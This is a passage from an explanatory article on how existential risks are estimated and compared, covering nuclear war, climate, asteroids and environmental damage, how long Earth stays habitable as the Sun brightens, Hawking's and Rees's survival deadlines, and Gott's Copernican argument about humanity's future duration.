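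Figures for food have the same problem. In the RAND assessment, the yearly chance of a failure in the world's main grain regions ranges from 0.25% to 50% under the present climate, depending on the crop and region. A failure with a 50% chance would happen every other year on average, so people must already live through such failures. The existential risk would come from failures that were much worse, lasted for years or struck every region together, and neither figure measures the chance of those.

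Baum also discusses the complications of catastrophes that unfold at different speeds or at the same time, both of which matter for environmental damage. Losing half the world's crops in one year would cause a famine, whereas the same loss over two centuries would give people time to adapt. A second disaster could occur while they were adapting.

He found that methods that are easier to use tend to give poorer results. In *Existential Risk Assessment* (2020), Beard, Rowe and Fox accepted this trade-off but argued that researchers could easily improve both ease of use and the quality of results. Much of what they had asked for, such as setting out one's reasoning and stating one's uncertainty, takes almost no effort.

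### Two numbers that travelled

In 2015 the Global Challenges Foundation, a Swedish organisation, published estimates by Dennis Pamlin and Stuart Armstrong for what they called "infinite impact", meaning the end of all human life or a collapse without recovery. Their definition is close to Ord's, so the two sets of figures are roughly comparable.

| Hazard | Foundation, 2015 | Ord, 2020 |
| --- | --- | --- |
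| Asteroid impact | 1 in 770,000 | 1 in 1,000,000, including comets |
| Nuclear war | 1 in 20,000 | 1 in 1,000 |
| Climate change | 1 in 10,000 over 200 years | 1 in 1,000 |
| Ecological collapse | No figure | 1 in 1,000, for other environmental damage |

The figures cover a century unless the table gives another period. The two sources give nearly the same figure for asteroids, but their figures for nuclear war differ by a factor of twenty. The Foundation's figure for climate change is twice its figure for nuclear war but covers twice as long, so at a constant rate the two would be equal over a century.

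The Foundation also gave no figure for a collapse of the global economic and social system or for bad global governance. When a reader sorts the list by probability, a missing figure has the same effect as a zero, even though it doesn't mean the risk is zero. Ecological collapse is therefore missing from the Foundation's ranking, while environmental damage other than climate change ties for first among the hazards in Ord's column.

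Pamlin and Armstrong based their figures on a literature review, workshops and personal judgment. Beard and colleagues criticise the lack of a transparent method for turning these sources into probabilities, and suggest using the Delphi technique for any update.

The other, older number comes from the *Stern Review*, a 2006 report on the economics of climate change for the British government. To decide how much weight to give the welfare of future people, the economist Nicholas Stern assumed a 0.1% chance each year that humanity would cease to exist. He did not mean this as a forecast. He thought the possibility of extinction was the only good reason to discount future welfare, and that people should not count for less because they were born later. At this rate, welfare a century ahead counts for e^(−0.1), or about 90%, of the same welfare today.

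The exact number made little difference for that purpose. If Stern had chosen 0.01%, the weight would have been 99% instead of 90%. But that choice would have cut the implied risk of extinction over a century from 9.5% to 1%. A 2016 report for the Global Challenges Foundation used Stern's assumption to suggest that a typical person was more likely to die in an extinction event than in a car crash, and news outlets repeated the 9.5% figure. That is higher than the 6% given by the tournament's experts and the 1% given by its superforecasters.

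Rowe and Beard warn about this kind of reuse. A figure produced to set a discount rate or draw attention to a problem may not be accurate enough for deciding where money should go. Stern's figure also covers all causes together, so it cannot be used to rank one hazard against another.

### Interactions and values

Besides criticising the quality of the probability estimates, Cremer and Kemp argue in *Democratising Risk* that the field uses arbitrary categories of risk, ignores advances in risk assessment elsewhere, and builds the values of a small group into analysis that looks neutral.

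They object to the categories partly because they leave out interactions. A list with one row for war and one for warming has no row for the two together. Suppose, for illustration, that there is a 10% chance of a major nuclear war this century and, independently, a 20% chance of severe warming. Suppose also that the chance of permanent collapse is 1% after war alone, 0.1% after warming alone, and 5% after both.

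| What happens | Chance | Chance of permanent collapse | Risk |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| War only | 8% | 1% | 0.08% |
| Warming only | 18% | 0.1% | 0.018% |
| Both | 2% | 5% | 0.1% |

The total risk is about 0.2%, half of which comes from the case where war and warming both happen. An analyst who assessed each hazard as if the other did not exist would get 0.1% for war and 0.02% for warming, and would miss two-fifths of the total.

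Willis and colleagues accept that hazards interact. They note that countries weakened by a nuclear war or a pandemic might struggle to deflect an asteroid, and that failing governments make conflict more likely. The Global Challenges Foundation has also moved toward this view. Its director wrote in the foreword to *Global Catastrophic Risks 2021* (2021) that solutions need a "multi-risk perspective".

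Interactions between risks are a reason to improve the calculations, but not necessarily to abandon them. A Bayesian network, one of the methods that Beard and colleagues rate most highly, records how the chance of each event depends on the others, as the example above does on a small scale. When they wrote, nobody had used one to study existential risk directly. Such a network would need a number for every dependence, including how strongly war depends on warming, which is what Ord and his critics disagree about.

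Cremer and Kemp's more fundamental objection concerns values. They say the most influential work in the field combines the views that people should explore ways of becoming more than human, that the best future contains the most total well-being, and that effects on the distant future should usually decide what people do now. They doubt that many people hold all three views. In one survey they cite, fewer than a quarter of philosophers favoured the broad family of moral theories to which the second view belongs. They concede that an unpopular view may still be right, but think it risky for a whole field to rely on one.

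Their clearest example comes from Bostrom's definition. If humanity lived fairly and sustainably for another billion years but developed little new technology, it would fail to reach its potential. Under the definition, that would be an existential catastrophe, as would extinction in a nuclear war. Many people would find it strange to put the two in one category. A reader who drops unfulfilled potential from the definition may rate the existential risk from environmental damage lower, because exhausted resources seem more likely to hold technology back than to kill everyone.

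Ranking the risks by expected deaths over the next century, with no extra weight for extinction, brings climate change close to nuclear war but still leaves asteroids far below both. In the illustrative nuclear chain, a 1.4% chance of a famine that kills more than half of humanity amounts to nearly 60 million expected deaths, and the Lancet Commission thought that preventing nuclear conflict would avoid 133 million by 2100. The projection of 529,000 climate deaths a year, if it held steady for a century, would give 53 million. A 1 in 120,000 chance of a 1 km asteroid that kills a quarter of humanity gives about 17,000.

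Cremer and Kemp want researchers to separate the study of how catastrophes happen from the question of how bad extinction would be, and they want a wider public to help decide what to do. That would make the value judgments easier to see. A citizens' assembly could say how much worse extinction is than the death of half of humanity, but it would still need estimates of how likely each one is.

### The case for rough numbers

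Beard and colleagues argue that governments and researchers cannot set priorities or weigh one risk against another without quantifying the risks to some extent. A government that refuses to compare hazards still has to divide its budget among them, which implies a comparison that nobody has written down or checked.

Ranking two risks takes less precision than forecasting either one. Rowe and Beard quote an estimate, with 90% confidence, that the yearly chance of an accidental nuclear war between the United States and Russia is between 0.001% and 7%. The top of the range is hard to believe as a constant rate, since it would imply well under a 1% chance of the peace since 1945. But even the bottom gives a chance of 1 in 1,000 over a century, more than 100 times the chance of an impact by a 1 km asteroid. Accidental nuclear war can therefore be ranked above such an impact, even though the range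 spans a factor of 7,000. The estimate cannot settle whether nuclear war ranks above climate change, because their ranges overlap.

Rowe and Beard also warn that a wrong or overconfident number can be worse than none if it repeats an existing bias. They note that policymakers often turn a range into a single figure, or treat a wide range as a reason to ignore the risk. If the upper limit remains high after much research, policymakers should instead take the risk more seriously.

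### Neglect and tractability

The largest risk is not always the best one to work on. People who give money to reduce global risks often consider two other things: how much effort already goes into a problem, and how far more effort would help. They call these neglect and tractability. For a small increase in spending, a rough formula is

risk removed per extra dollar = risk × share removed by doubling the spending ÷ present spending

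In an invented example, hazard A carries a risk of 1 in 1,000 and receives $1 trillion a year. Hazard B carries a risk of 1 in 10,000 and receives $100 million a year. If doubling the spending on either hazard would cut its risk by a tenth, an extra dollar spent on B would reduce risk 1,000 times as much as a dollar spent on A, even though A's risk is ten times as high. If nothing could be done about B, the extra dollar should go to A.

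Asteroids once scored well on both counts. Congress told NASA to look for those larger than 1 km, and telescopes have since found nearly all of them, so the next telescope has fewer left to find. Comets remain more neglected. Willis and colleagues note that most planetary defence concentrates on asteroids, and that astronomers may not discover a comet until a few years or even months before it hits. By the earlier estimate, comets account for about half of the remaining risk from 10 km objects.

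Nuclear war is a larger risk but harder to reduce. Governments could cut arsenals, ease tensions, build shelters and store food, but strategists disagree about whether some of these measures help. Shelters might help a country survive a nuclear attack, but some strategists think vulnerability makes deterrence more credible, in which case shelters could make war more likely. The MacArthur Foundation's withdrawal made the subject more neglected but did not make the risk easier to reduce.

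For climate change, by contrast, Willis and colleagues list many ways to cut emissions and adapt, and governments and companies already spend heavily on them. Research on extreme warming gets far less attention, so a donor who ranks climate change below nuclear war might still find that a study of societies at 5°C of warming was the best use of the next million dollars. Kuhlemann's argument about slow, unglamorous problems applies best here, because the first serious work on a neglected problem such as soil loss can be unusually valuable.

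The RAND team recommend a mix of actions and emphasize those that reduce several risks together. Governments can adopt such measures without choosing between hazards. Stored grain, hardier crops and ways of making food without sunlight would help after a nuclear war or a large impact, and the first two would also help if harvests failed in several grain regions in a hotter climate. To decide how much to spend on them, a government would need to know how likely the world's food supply is to fail from any cause. None of these lists of separate hazards gives that probability.

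## Physical limits on how long the Earth stays habitable

Even if people avoided every catastrophe described so far, the Earth would not stay habitable for ever, because the Sun is slowly getting brighter. Fusion turns hydrogen in the Sun's core into helium, which makes the core denser. The core contracts and fusion speeds up. When the Earth was young, the Sun was 20 to 30% fainter than it is now. Haqq-Misra and Wolf (2026), in *Maximum Lifetime of the Vegetative Biosphere*, calculate its future brightness with the formula

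S/S₀ = 1 ÷ (1 − 0.38t/4.55)

where S is the sunlight reaching the Earth, S₀ is today's amount and t is the number of billions of years from now. Sunlight increases by about 0.8% over the next 100 million years, 9% over a billion years and 20% over 2 billion. In about 5 billion years the Sun will swell into a red giant and probably swallow the Earth, but the surface will have become uninhabitable long before then.

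The Sun's gradual brightening adds practically nothing to the risk in this century. In Haqq-Misra and Wolf's simulations, 500 million years of brightening warm the Earth by about 8°C if carbon dioxide stays at 400 ppm. Human emissions are now warming it more than a million times as fast.

How long the Earth stays habitable depends on which organisms it has to support. Astronomers usually call a planet habitable if it can keep liquid water on its surface, and the Earth could do so at temperatures that would kill every mammal.

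| Limit | Time from now | What it would end |
| --- | --- | --- |
| A hot supercontinent | About 250 million years | Life outdoors for people and most other mammals, on most of the land |
| Too little carbon dioxide for trees, wheat and rice | 500 to 800 million years | Most of today's vegetation |
| Loss of oxygen | About 1.1 billion years | Animals |
| Too little carbon dioxide, or too much heat, for the hardiest plants | 0.9 to 1.9 billion years | All land plants |
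| Start of ocean loss, in three-dimensional models | 1.1 to 2.2 billion years | Eventually, nearly all life |
| Loss of the last cool refuges | Up to 2.8 billion years | Microbes |

### A supercontinent too hot for most mammals

Every few hundred million years, the drifting continents join into one. In *The coming extinction of land mammals* (2023), Farnsworth, Lo and colleagues simulated the climate of Pangaea Ultima, a supercontinent that could form in the tropics in about 250 million years. They compared its heat and humidity with what mammals can tolerate.

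The supercontinent would be hot because the Sun would be about 2.5% brighter, most of the land would be far from the sea, and colliding plates would feed volcanoes that release carbon dioxide. Temperatures of 40 to 50°C would be widespread, and only 8 to 16% of the land would be habitable for mammals, according to the University of Bristol's *New research reveals extreme heat likely to wipe out humans and mammals* (2023). The 8% figure assumes 1,120 ppm of carbon dioxide. About 66% of land is habitable for most mammals today, according to Scientific American's *Pangaea Ultima, the Next Supercontinent, May Doom Mammals to Far-Future Extinction*. People could not cool themselves by sweating on the humid coasts and would have little water in the desert interior.

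Another projection has the continents meeting around the North Pole instead of in the tropics. Mammals would probably continue to dominate there, the geochemist Jessica Whiteside told Scientific American for *Will the Next Supercontinent Really Drive Mammals to Extinction?*. The level of carbon dioxide depends partly on where mountains rise, which nobody can predict so far ahead. Mammals could also burrow or come out only at night, although the evidence so far suggests that they evolve a tolerance for heat slowly, if at all. Farnsworth's team did not assess whales or other sea mammals.

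Even the worst case might not end humanity. If the supercontinent had as much land as today's continents, 8% of it would be about 12 million square kilometres, which is larger than Canada. Whether people could live there would depend on how much food they could grow.

Mammals will probably face another impact like Chicxulub before the Earth becomes uninhabitable for them. Objects 10 km across hit the Earth once every 100 million years on average, so the chance of at least one such impact in the next 250 million years is 1 − e^(−2.5), or 92%, unless people learn to deflect them.

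### When plants run out of carbon dioxide

A brighter Sun also threatens plants, because it speeds up the removal of carbon dioxide from the air. Rain dissolves some of the gas, and the acidic water reacts with silicate rock. Rivers carry the products to the sea, where animals build them into shells that settle on the seabed. Moving plates drag some of the shells into the mantle, where heat frees the carbon dioxide and volcanoes return it to the air.

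Silicate weathering, the reaction of carbon dioxide with rock, goes faster in a warmer climate. As the Sun brightens, weathering removes more carbon dioxide from the air, which weakens the greenhouse effect and offsets some of the warming. This has helped keep the Earth's temperature fairly stable for billions of years, but plants need that carbon dioxide to grow.

Lovelock and Whitfield made the first well-known estimate in 1982. They thought plants would starve in about 100 million years, when carbon dioxide fell to 150 ppm, roughly the limit for C3 plants. These are the most common kind and include trees, wheat and rice. In 1992 Caldeira and Kasting pointed out that C4 plants, such as maize and sugar cane, concentrate carbon dioxide inside their leaves and can survive on about 10 ppm. They calculated that these plants would last another 900 million years, and most later estimates have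 also been near a billion years.

Graham, Halevy and Abbot (2024), in *Substantial extension of the lifetime of the terrestrial biosphere*, raised the estimate to as much as 1.86 billion years. The main change was in how strongly weathering responds to temperature. They used the standard formula

W/W₀ = e^((T − T₀)/Tₑ) × (p/p₀)^β

where W is the rate of weathering, T is the average temperature and p is the amount of carbon dioxide in the soil. W₀, T₀ and p₀ are reference values close to today's. Tₑ is the warming that would multiply the rate by e, or about 2.7, so a small Tₑ means that weathering is very sensitive to temperature. β sets how strongly it responds to carbon dioxide.

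Over long periods, weathering has to remove carbon dioxide as fast as volcanoes supply it. If volcanic output doesn't change, W/W₀ stays at 1, and a fall in p has to balance any warming. With Caldeira and Kasting's values (Tₑ = 13.7°C and β = 0.25), warming of 10°C would cut the carbon dioxide in soil to about 5% of its present level. Graham and colleagues preferred values that fit evidence about past climates (Tₑ = 31°C and β = 0.41). With these, the same warming would cut it to about 46%.

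The table separates the effect of this change from that of the limit for plants.

| Estimate | Lowest carbon dioxide for plants | Response of weathering to warming | Time left for land plants |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Lovelock and Whitfield | 150 ppm | Not modelled | 0.1 billion years |
| Caldeira and Kasting | 10 ppm | Strong | 0.9 billion years |
| Graham and colleagues, older weathering values | 2.9 ppm | Strong | 1.3 billion years |
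| Graham and colleagues, newer values with the 1992 limit | 10 ppm | Weak | About 1.8 billion years |
| Graham and colleagues, newer values | 2.9 ppm | Weak | About 1.8 billion years |

With weak weathering, plants die of heat rather than from a lack of carbon dioxide. Roots and soil fungi normally keep soil much richer in carbon dioxide than air, which speeds up weathering. As plants decline, the soil holds less carbon dioxide and weathering slows. In the simulation, carbon dioxide in the air stops falling about 1.1 billion years from now and then rises for a time.

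How long plants survive then depends on how much heat they can stand. Earlier studies assumed a limit of 50°C, which would give about 1.6 billion years. Graham and colleagues chose 65°C because one grass that grows in geothermally heated soil stays healthy through weeks of ten-hour exposures at that temperature. The grass needs help from a virus-infected fungus to do this, so it is weak evidence for a limit on all land plants. Both limits refer to the Earth's average temperature, so some plants could survive longer near the poles or on mountains.

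Graham and colleagues do not rule out plants dying from a lack of carbon dioxide, because one recent study of clays suggests that weathering is strongly sensitive to temperature. Across the full range of values the team tested, plants survive for another 0.5 to 1.86 billion years.

Zhu, Graham and Abbot (2025), in *Seafloor Weathering and Stochastic Outgassing Unlikely to Significantly Shorten the Future Lifespan*, included the weathering of rock on the ocean floor in their model. If this weathering responds strongly to temperature, plants starve after about 1.5 billion years. Starting from that case, they varied volcanic output at random, running 10,000 simulations for each of six settings. Fewer than 1% of simulations lost their land plants within 800 million years when the swings in output were small, compared with 84% when the swings were largest. The setting that best matches reconstructions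 of past volcanic activity falls between these two, and a sizeable share of its simulations also lost their plants early. The 1.5-billion-year estimate is therefore less secure than the paper's title suggests, although the model may exaggerate the danger because it often lets volcanic output fall almost to zero.

Most of this work relied on climate models that treat the Earth as a single point. Haqq-Misra and Wolf used a three-dimensional model, which generally gave less warming for the same increase in sunlight. They examined two extremes. In the first, carbon dioxide stays at 400 ppm and land plants overheat after 1.68 to 1.87 billion years, depending on the heat limit assumed. In the second, weathering keeps the temperature at today's 15°C, and carbon dioxide falls to 10 ppm after 1.35 billion years, 450 million years later than Caldeira and Kasting calculated for the same 10 ppm limit.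 Cacti and similar plants, which take in carbon dioxide at night, might survive on 1 ppm and last for 1.84 billion years, but this limit is a guess because biologists have little data on such plants. Haqq-Misra and Wolf did not simulate weathering itself, and the real outcome may lie between these extremes.

People would struggle to survive earlier. In Graham and colleagues' two main simulations, C3 plants die out after 500 or 800 million years, leaving farmers with maize and other C4 crops. If carbon dioxide stayed at 400 ppm, the Earth would be about 12°C warmer in 900 million years. Sherwood and Huber estimate that this much warming would make most of the places where people now live too hot to survive outdoors.

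### The loss of oxygen

Plants and algae produce the oxygen that animals breathe. In *The future life span of Earth's oxygenated atmosphere*, Ozaki and Reinhard (2021) simulated the air, oceans and crust about 400,000 times, from 600 million years ago to the present. They kept the 4,787 runs that ended with roughly today's air, seawater and temperature, and continued those into the future. On average, oxygen stayed above 1% of its present level for another 1.08 billion years, give or take 140 million.

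In the model, photosynthesis declines as carbon dioxide runs short and temperatures rise, while material from the mantle keeps reacting with oxygen and removing it. The final collapse is fast, with oxygen falling from 10% of today's level to 1% in only about 30 million years and ending at less than a millionth. Removing land plants from the model hardly changes the date of the collapse.

People would suffocate well before oxygen fell to 10% of its present level. The air at the top of Everest contains about a third as much oxygen as air at sea level, and most climbers need bottled oxygen there. Ozaki and Reinhard chose their thresholds to work out how long astronomers could detect oxygen on a planet like the Earth.

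They describe the eventual loss of oxygen as a robust result, but its date is less certain. They assumed that weathering is more sensitive to temperature than Graham and colleagues think. If Graham and colleagues are right, photosynthesis could continue for longer, and oxygen might last longer too. The loss of oxygen might even help some plants, because the enzyme that captures carbon dioxide sometimes captures oxygen instead. In the *White Paper on Phototrophic Biosignatures* (2026), Graham and Tim Lyons recommend that future models account for this.

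### The loss of the oceans

The Earth could lose its oceans through a moist greenhouse, in which water slowly escapes to space, or a runaway greenhouse, in which the oceans evaporate. Models that treat the atmosphere as a single column of air put both limits relatively early. *Climate Sensitivity to Carbon Dioxide and Moist Greenhouse threshold of Earth-like planets* (2019) cites column models in which a moist greenhouse begins with 1.5% more sunlight. By the formula above, that is about 180 million years away. The column model in *Validation of Habitable Zone Limits with a New Radiative-Convective Equilibrium Climate Model* (2026) reaches a runaway greenhouse at 7.1% more sunlight, or in about 800 million years.

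Column models often assume that the lower atmosphere holds as much water vapour as it can. Such air can send only about 282 watts per square metre back to space, and a runaway greenhouse effect begins if the Earth absorbs more. But real humidity varies from place to place. Leconte, Forget and colleagues (2013) used a three-dimensional model in *Increased insolation threshold for runaway greenhouse processes on Earth like planets* and found that dry air sinking over the subtropics lets extra heat escape. Clouds formed higher up and trapped more heat, which partly worked against this. The runaway began when average sunlight reached about 375 watts per square metre, 10% more than today, which will happen in about 1.1 billion years. Until then, the upper atmosphere stayed too cold and dry for much water to escape to space.

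Wolf and Toon (2015), in *The evolution of habitable climates under the brightening sun*, used a different three-dimensional model and got later dates. With 12.5% more sunlight, the Earth's average temperature jumped to more than 57°C. Water did not escape in significant amounts until sunlight had increased by 19%, and there was still no runaway at 21%. Haqq-Misra and Wolf estimate that sunlight will reach these last two levels in about 2.1 and 2.2 billion years.

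The models' temperatures also differ widely. Graham and colleagues report that, with 10% more sunlight and nearly the same carbon dioxide, Leconte's model gives an average of about 62°C and a 2018 simulation by Wolf and colleagues gives 34°C. The 2015 version of Wolf's model gives 59°C with 12.5% more sunlight, while the 2026 version gives only 36°C with 14.3% more. Any single date for the loss of the oceans could easily be wrong by hundreds of millions of years.

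These dates mark only when the loss begins or becomes unavoidable. Wolf (2017), in *Constraints on Climate and Habitability for Earth-like Exoplanets*, calculated that a planet with an average temperature of about 82°C would take roughly a billion years to lose as much water as the Earth's oceans hold. A lack of oxygen could slow the loss further. *The Oxygen Valve on Hydrogen Escape Since the Great Oxidation Event* (2025) explains that less oxygen means less ozone, which may cool the air at the height where water vapour enters the upper atmosphere and so let less of it through. The models behind the dates above do not include this chemistry.

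Microbes might survive at high altitudes or near the poles for up to 2.8 billion years. Without water, the Earth's plates should eventually stop moving. Volcanic gases could then build up until the Earth closely resembled Venus, according to *Venus as an Analog for Hot Earths* (2018).

### What technology could change

All these estimates assume that nobody intervenes. People could survive for some time in cooled buildings and grow crops in greenhouses with added carbon dioxide. To protect the rest of life on Earth, they would have to reduce the sunlight reaching the planet, for example with sunshades in space or reflective particles in the stratosphere.

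Offsetting a billion years of solar brightening would require blocking about a twelfth of the sunlight. A sunshade could grow very slowly, because sunlight increases by only about one part in 10 billion each year. Besides limiting heat, the shade would keep weathering from speeding up, so carbon dioxide would fall much less. When Ozaki and Reinhard repeated their simulations with a Sun that never brightened, the long-term decline in oxygen disappeared.

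But if the shade failed a billion years from now, the Earth would eventually warm by about 13°C in Haqq-Misra and Wolf's model, with carbon dioxide at 400 ppm. They also mention two longer-lasting solutions that others have proposed, moving the Earth to a wider orbit and removing matter from the Sun so that it burns more slowly. Both are far beyond what people can do now.

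## Predictions that humanity has a century, a millennium or millions of years left

The Sun should allow the Earth to remain habitable for at least about 200 million years, but the best-known predictions give humanity far less time. Between 2010 and 2017, the physicist Stephen Hawking spoke of deadlines of 200, 1,000 and 100 years. He gave reasons for concern but no calculation for any of these deadlines.

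### Hawking's deadlines

The 200-year figure comes from a 2010 interview with Stephen Hawking. According to the transcript in Big Think's *Abandon Earth—Or Face Extinction*, he said that if people could avoid disaster for two centuries, "our species should be safe, as we spread into space". He called himself an optimist. The Christian Science Monitor's *Stephen Hawking says humanity is doomed unless it takes to the stars* turned this into a warning that people might have "less than 200 years" to work out how to leave Earth.

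Hawking told Big Think that humanity's survival had been in doubt several times, as in the Cuban missile crisis, and that he expected such moments to become more frequent. He also pointed to growing populations, finite resources and inherited aggression. These are reasons to expect danger, but they don't explain why it should last 200 years rather than 100 or 500. Except for climate change, the hazards in the Monitor's report were sudden: nuclear or biological war, an asteroid, and a nearby exploding star or burst of gamma rays.

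In 2016 Stephen Hawking told the Oxford Union that he did not think "we will survive another 1,000 years without escaping beyond our fragile planet", according to EcoWatch's *Stephen Hawking*. He also said that year, in the closest he came to a calculation, that the risk of a disaster in any one year may be low but "adds up over time", becoming "a near certainty" within 1,000 or 10,000 years. The Christian Science Monitor's *Why Stephen Hawking says we have 1,000 years* lists nuclear terrorism, climate change and AI as his main worries for the coming century.

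Hawking's figure of 100 years comes from publicity for a 2017 BBC programme. In the version in Learning on Screen's *The Search For A New Earth* (2017), people must settle another planet within a century because of climate change, "overdue asteroid strikes", epidemics and population growth. The version in the University of Manchester's *BBC TWO* leaves out asteroids and adds pollution and deforestation, so slow damage played a larger part here than in his earlier warnings. In The Open University's transcript of a clip, Hawking says that "to stay risks annihilation" but gives no number of years.

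In an opinion piece for Fox News, another physicist asked what experiment had cut Hawking's estimate tenfold in a few months, and answered that there was none. The criticism is fair, but the figures are less inconsistent than they look. Hawking could believe that disaster on Earth was nearly certain within 1,000 years, that the worst danger would last for 200 years, and that people should have a home beyond Earth within 100.

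Some scientists objected to making such predictions at all. John Sterman of MIT told Live Science, in *How to Avoid Stephen Hawking's Dark Prediction for Humanity*, that it is "foolish" to speculate about how long humanity will survive, because the answer depends on what people choose to do.

### Rees's even odds

In his 2003 book *Our Final Century*, the astronomer Martin Rees put the odds at "no better than 50-50 that our present civilisation on earth" would survive to the end of the century. His estimate is about civilisation, which humanity could outlive, but people often repeat it as an even chance of human extinction.

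Rees worried most about new technology in the hands of a few people. In *A planet on the brink of oblivion*, Rees (2003) argued that engineered viruses might one day give ordinary citizens the destructive power that only the leaders of nuclear superpowers had held. His odds are a single figure that also covers environmental disasters and hazards from space (The Independent, *Our Final Century by Martin Rees*), so they cannot be used to rank these threats.

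Tickell (2003), in *A darker future for our pale blue dot*, quoted the odds but doubted them, having more faith in human ingenuity. He thought population growth, pollution, climate change and species loss were all getting worse but did not threaten the survival of civilisation.

Rees made a much narrower prediction in a $400 bet with the psychologist Steven Pinker. According to the writer Matt Ridley, Rees would win if one case of "bioterror or bioerror" caused a million casualties within six months, provided that those six months began before 2021. Covid-19 caused well over a million casualties, but nobody has settled whether it came from a laboratory. In 2022 the two men agreed that Rees would win if, by the end of 2024, two of 11 listed public health agencies had judged a laboratory leak more likely than not. Pinker (2024), in *Betting men*, wrote of "my winning the bet" and admitted that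 neither man had foreseen the need for rigorous criteria.

Neither result would have tested the 50-50 odds, because a million casualties is only about 1 in 8,000 of the world's people. In a later interview, reported in CSER's *Sunday Times interview Martin Rees*, Rees expected a "bumpy ride through this century" with some catastrophic setbacks. He worried little about asteroids because the chance of a strike is known and very small.

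### What the deadlines imply per century

Hawking's remark that the yearly chance "adds up" is the hazard-rate formula in words, so it can be turned into a rate. Suppose that "near certainty" means 95%. If the yearly rate h is constant, a 95% chance of disaster within 1,000 years means that

e^(−1000h) = 0.05

which gives h = 0.003, or 0.3% a year. The chance over one century is then 1 − e^(−0.3), or about 26%. Taking "near certainty" as 90% would give 21%, and 99% would give 37%.

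The table converts other estimates in the same way. One comes from an updated version of *The Economics of p(doom)* (2025), which reports that, as of March 2026, users of the forecasting site Metaculus gave a mean estimate of 5% for extinction or near-extinction by 2100.

| Estimate | What would happen | Chance per century | Even chance within | Mean wait |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Rees, 50% this century | End of present civilisation | 50% | 100 years | 140 years |
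| Hawking, 95% within 1,000 years | Disaster to the Earth | 26% | 230 years | 330 years |
| Ord, 1 in 6 per century | Existential catastrophe | 17% | 380 years | 550 years |
| Metaculus, 5% by 2100 | Extinction or close to it | 7% | 1,000 years | 1,400 years |
| Hawking, 95% within 10,000 years | Disaster to the Earth | 3% | 2,300 years | 3,300 years |
| Superforecasters, 1% by 2100 | Extinction | 1.3% | 5,400 years | 7,800 years |
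| Ord, nuclear war alone, 1 in 1,000 | Existential catastrophe | 0.1% | 69,000 years | 100,000 years |

The mean wait is longer than the time to an even chance because a few very long survivals pull the average up.

Converted in this way, Hawking's 1,000 years looks less eccentric, because it implies a risk per century between the estimates of Rees and Ord, who both wrote books on the subject. But his phrase "1,000 or 10,000 years" covers risks from 26% to 3% per century, a range that includes both the Metaculus figure and Ord's. The headlines reported only the shorter period.

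The formula also shows that if asteroids strike at a constant rate, a long gap since the last strike does not raise the chance of one next year, so it is wrong to call a strike "overdue".

Nor can the years since 2016 test the prediction. Even at 0.3% a year, the chance of getting through a decade is 97%.

### Why the rate may not stay constant

None of these people published a constant rate of risk. Ord's estimate of 1 in 6 covers only the next hundred years, and Hawking expected the danger to fall once people had settled other planets. Philosophers call the idea that the danger is temporary the "time of perils". The Global Priorities Institute's *Summary* of a paper by Thorstad defines it as fewer than 50 centuries of high risk followed by a risk of less than 1% per century.

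The expected wait before an existential catastrophe can be much longer if the risk later falls. If the risk is 1 in 6 in each of the next two centuries and then drops to 1 in 10,000 per century, which is Ord's figure for all natural risks together, the chance of surviving both dangerous centuries is 25/36, or 69%, and the expected wait after them is another million years. The mean wait from today is then nearly 700,000 years, compared with about 550 years if the risk stayed at 1 in 6, although the risk this century is the same in both cases.

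Thorstad finds the arguments for such a fall unconvincing, including the one Hawking relied on. Settling other planets would reduce some risks, but the *Summary* notes that it is unlikely to help against the most worrying ones, such as bioterrorism and misaligned AI. A colony would be a better safeguard against an asteroid, which can hit only one planet at a time. It might also help after a nuclear war, if it could survive without supplies from Earth.

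The rate could rise instead, as Rees feared it would if destructive technology became cheaper. If a risk of 1 in 1,000 per century doubled every century, disaster would become more likely than not in the tenth century from now, compared with after 69,000 years at the constant rate.

Uncertainty about the rate also affects how long humanity can expect to last, even if the rate never changes. Someone who thinks the true risk per century is equally likely to be 1 in 6 or 1 in 1,000 would put this century's risk at the average, about 8%. A constant 8% risk would give a mean wait of about 1,100 years, but hers is about 50,000 because she gives even odds to the much safer world. If humanity then survived for 1,000 years, that would be good evidence for the lower figure, and her estimate for the next century would fall to 2.4%.

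*Human Extinction A Demographic Perspective* (2025) calculates that the human population would reach zero by 2394, without any disaster, if the number of children under five for each adult aged 15 to 44 kept falling as it has over a recent five-year period. The paper contrasts this with the writer Henry Gee's view that humans will go extinct within 10,000 years. The calculation is weak evidence about the population in 2394, because communities that kept having large families would make up a growing share of the population.

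### Gott's argument from the present moment

The astrophysicist J. Richard Gott tried to predict how long humanity would last without estimating any hazard. He had the idea in 1969 while visiting the Berlin Wall, then eight years old. Gott (1997) recalls in *A grim reckoning* that he had not gone to see the Wall built or knocked down, so he was probably seeing it at a random moment in its life. There was a 50% chance that this moment fell in the middle half of the Wall's life. At the start of that middle half, the Wall would have three times its current age left to stand, and at the end, a third of its current age. He told a friend that there was a 50% chance it would last between two and two-thirds and 24 more years, and it came down 20 years later.

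*Implications of the Copernican principle for our future prospects* (1993) applies the same reasoning to the human species, with 95% confidence instead of 50%. The Copernican principle, an established idea in astronomy, is that the Earth has no special place in the universe. Gott extended it to time by assuming that the present is not a special moment either.

Call the past duration p, the future duration f and the total T. If the present is equally likely to fall anywhere within T, there is a 95% chance that it falls in neither the first fortieth nor the last. At the early edge of that range, p is T/40 and f is 39T/40, so the future is 39 times as long as the past. At the late edge the proportions are reversed. With 95% probability, therefore,

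p/39 < f < 39p

*Homo sapiens* is about 200,000 years old. Dividing by 39 gives about 5,100 years, and multiplying by 39 gives 7.8 million.

By the same reasoning, the chance that the future will be at least Y times as long as the past is 1/(1 + Y). Humanity, with a past of about 200,000 years, therefore has an even chance of lasting at least another 200,000. The chance that it will end within 1,000 years is about 0.5%, and within a century about 0.05%. The century figure is roughly 500 times lower than the 26% implied by Hawking's 1,000 years.

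Gott tested the rule on theater shows and political leaders. On the day his 1993 paper came out, he listed the 44 plays and musicals running on and off Broadway. Gott (2007), in *Longevity of the Human Spaceflight Program*, reports that 40 had closed, all within the predicted limits. He did the same for the 313 heads of state and government in power that day. Of the 312 cases decided by 2003, 295 (94.6%) fell within the limits.

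The upper limit of each prediction is 1,521 times the lower one, so a prediction can be correct but almost uninformative. For Gott himself, then 46, the rule predicted between 1.2 and 1,806 more years of life.

### Dogs, birthdays and atoms

The physicist Carlton Caves has made the most detailed case against the rule. He agrees that, for things of any kind, half of those in progress at a given moment are in the first half of their lives. But he argues that this applies only when their ages are unknown. Once people know a thing's age, their prediction should depend on what they know about how long such things last.

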